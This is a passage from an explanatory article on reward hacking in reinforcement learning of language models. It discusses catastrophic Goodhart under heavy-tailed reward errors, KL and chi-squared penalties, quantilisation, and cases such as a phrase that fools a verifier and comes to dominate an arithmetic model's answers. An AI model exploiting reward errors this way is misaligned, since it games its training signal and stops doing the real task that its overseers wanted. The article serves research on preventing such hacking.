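| t | Share of answers with rewards above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail | χ² divergence, heavy tail |
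|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 percent | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 0.001 percent | 0.0003 | 10 | 100 million |

When the reward errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can make the KL penalty negligible by exploiting rarer and larger errors. It still gives its usual answers at least 99 percent of the time, so its true reward hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

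Choosing at random among answers above a threshold has the same weakness. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true reward of the chosen answers returns to what it was without a threshold. The quantilising agent in a CRMDP avoids this because its rewards can't exceed 1 and the number of corrupt states is limited.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models overrated. If a policy wrote the best of these in 1 percent of its answers, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They could not search every sequence,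 so larger errors may exist.

Light-tailed errors alone don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall during optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors also depended on the true reward. Such dependence can do harm even when the errors average to zero. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and only answers with true rewards between −1 and 1 have errors, which are often larger than 1. Almost all of the highest observed rewards then go to these answers, so selecting more strongly for observed reward can't raise the average true reward much above 1.

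A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 cannot produce heavy-tailed rewards, although it can still accept wrong answers. Limiting the reward can cause a different error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to increase gains or reduce losses that are already beyond the cap.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which gives large probability ratios more weight than KL does. One version is log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The paper proves that a fixed limit on this divergence keeps the average observed reward bounded. The proof covers many heavy tails, but not ones as heavy as 1/t³.

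### What these limits cost

An agent that stays near its reference policy gives up some of the true reward it could have earned, and how much depends on the reference policy. In the insulin simulation, the χ² penalty on visits achieved about 86 percent of the improvement that training on the true reward did. In the pandemic simulation, the best of the six penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues tried achieved only about 21 percent. If the reference policy is already close to optimal, then by the theorem any policy with a positive bound is too. But if the only improvements lie in states that the reference policy never visits, no policy can have a positive bound.

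The penalties also can't distinguish reward errors from real achievements. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises KL penalties, reward clipping and early stopping for limiting how much a policy can gain whether or not its reward is correct. Suppose a model rarely finds a certain proof and just as rarely writes a phrase that fools the verifier. Making either one equally common requires the same visit ratio, so the penalty is the same.

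This can happen with common behaviour too. The phrase "reason step by" ruined one of the arithmetic models of Egashira and colleagues. Before training, the phrase appeared in 12.8 percent of the model's answers, and about 16.2 percent of answers were right. If all questions were alike, putting the phrase in every answer would require a KL divergence of at least 2.1, and getting every answer right would require at least 1.8. A limit strict enough to keep the phrase from taking over would also have kept the model from mastering the task.

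A KL penalty can still prevent a hack from displacing right answers. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, shows that the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference policy's ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs with equal rewards. In the earlier example, where the hack started out twice as common as the right answer, it therefore stays twice as common. Accuracy can rise to nearly a third but no further, whatever the weight of the penalty. This agrees with the proof by Moya and colleagues that verifier feedback alone can't guarantee control over hacks.

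A reward model that gives more cautious scores can reduce the need for a KL penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. The researchers then fine-tuned the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, and report that policies trained on it no longer needed the penalty.

Designers could also combine these limits with feedback from a second source. Everitt and colleagues suggest using quantilisation where decoupled feedback nearly reveals the true reward but leaves the rewards of some states uncertain. They leave open whether the combination would have a stronger guarantee than quantilisation alone.
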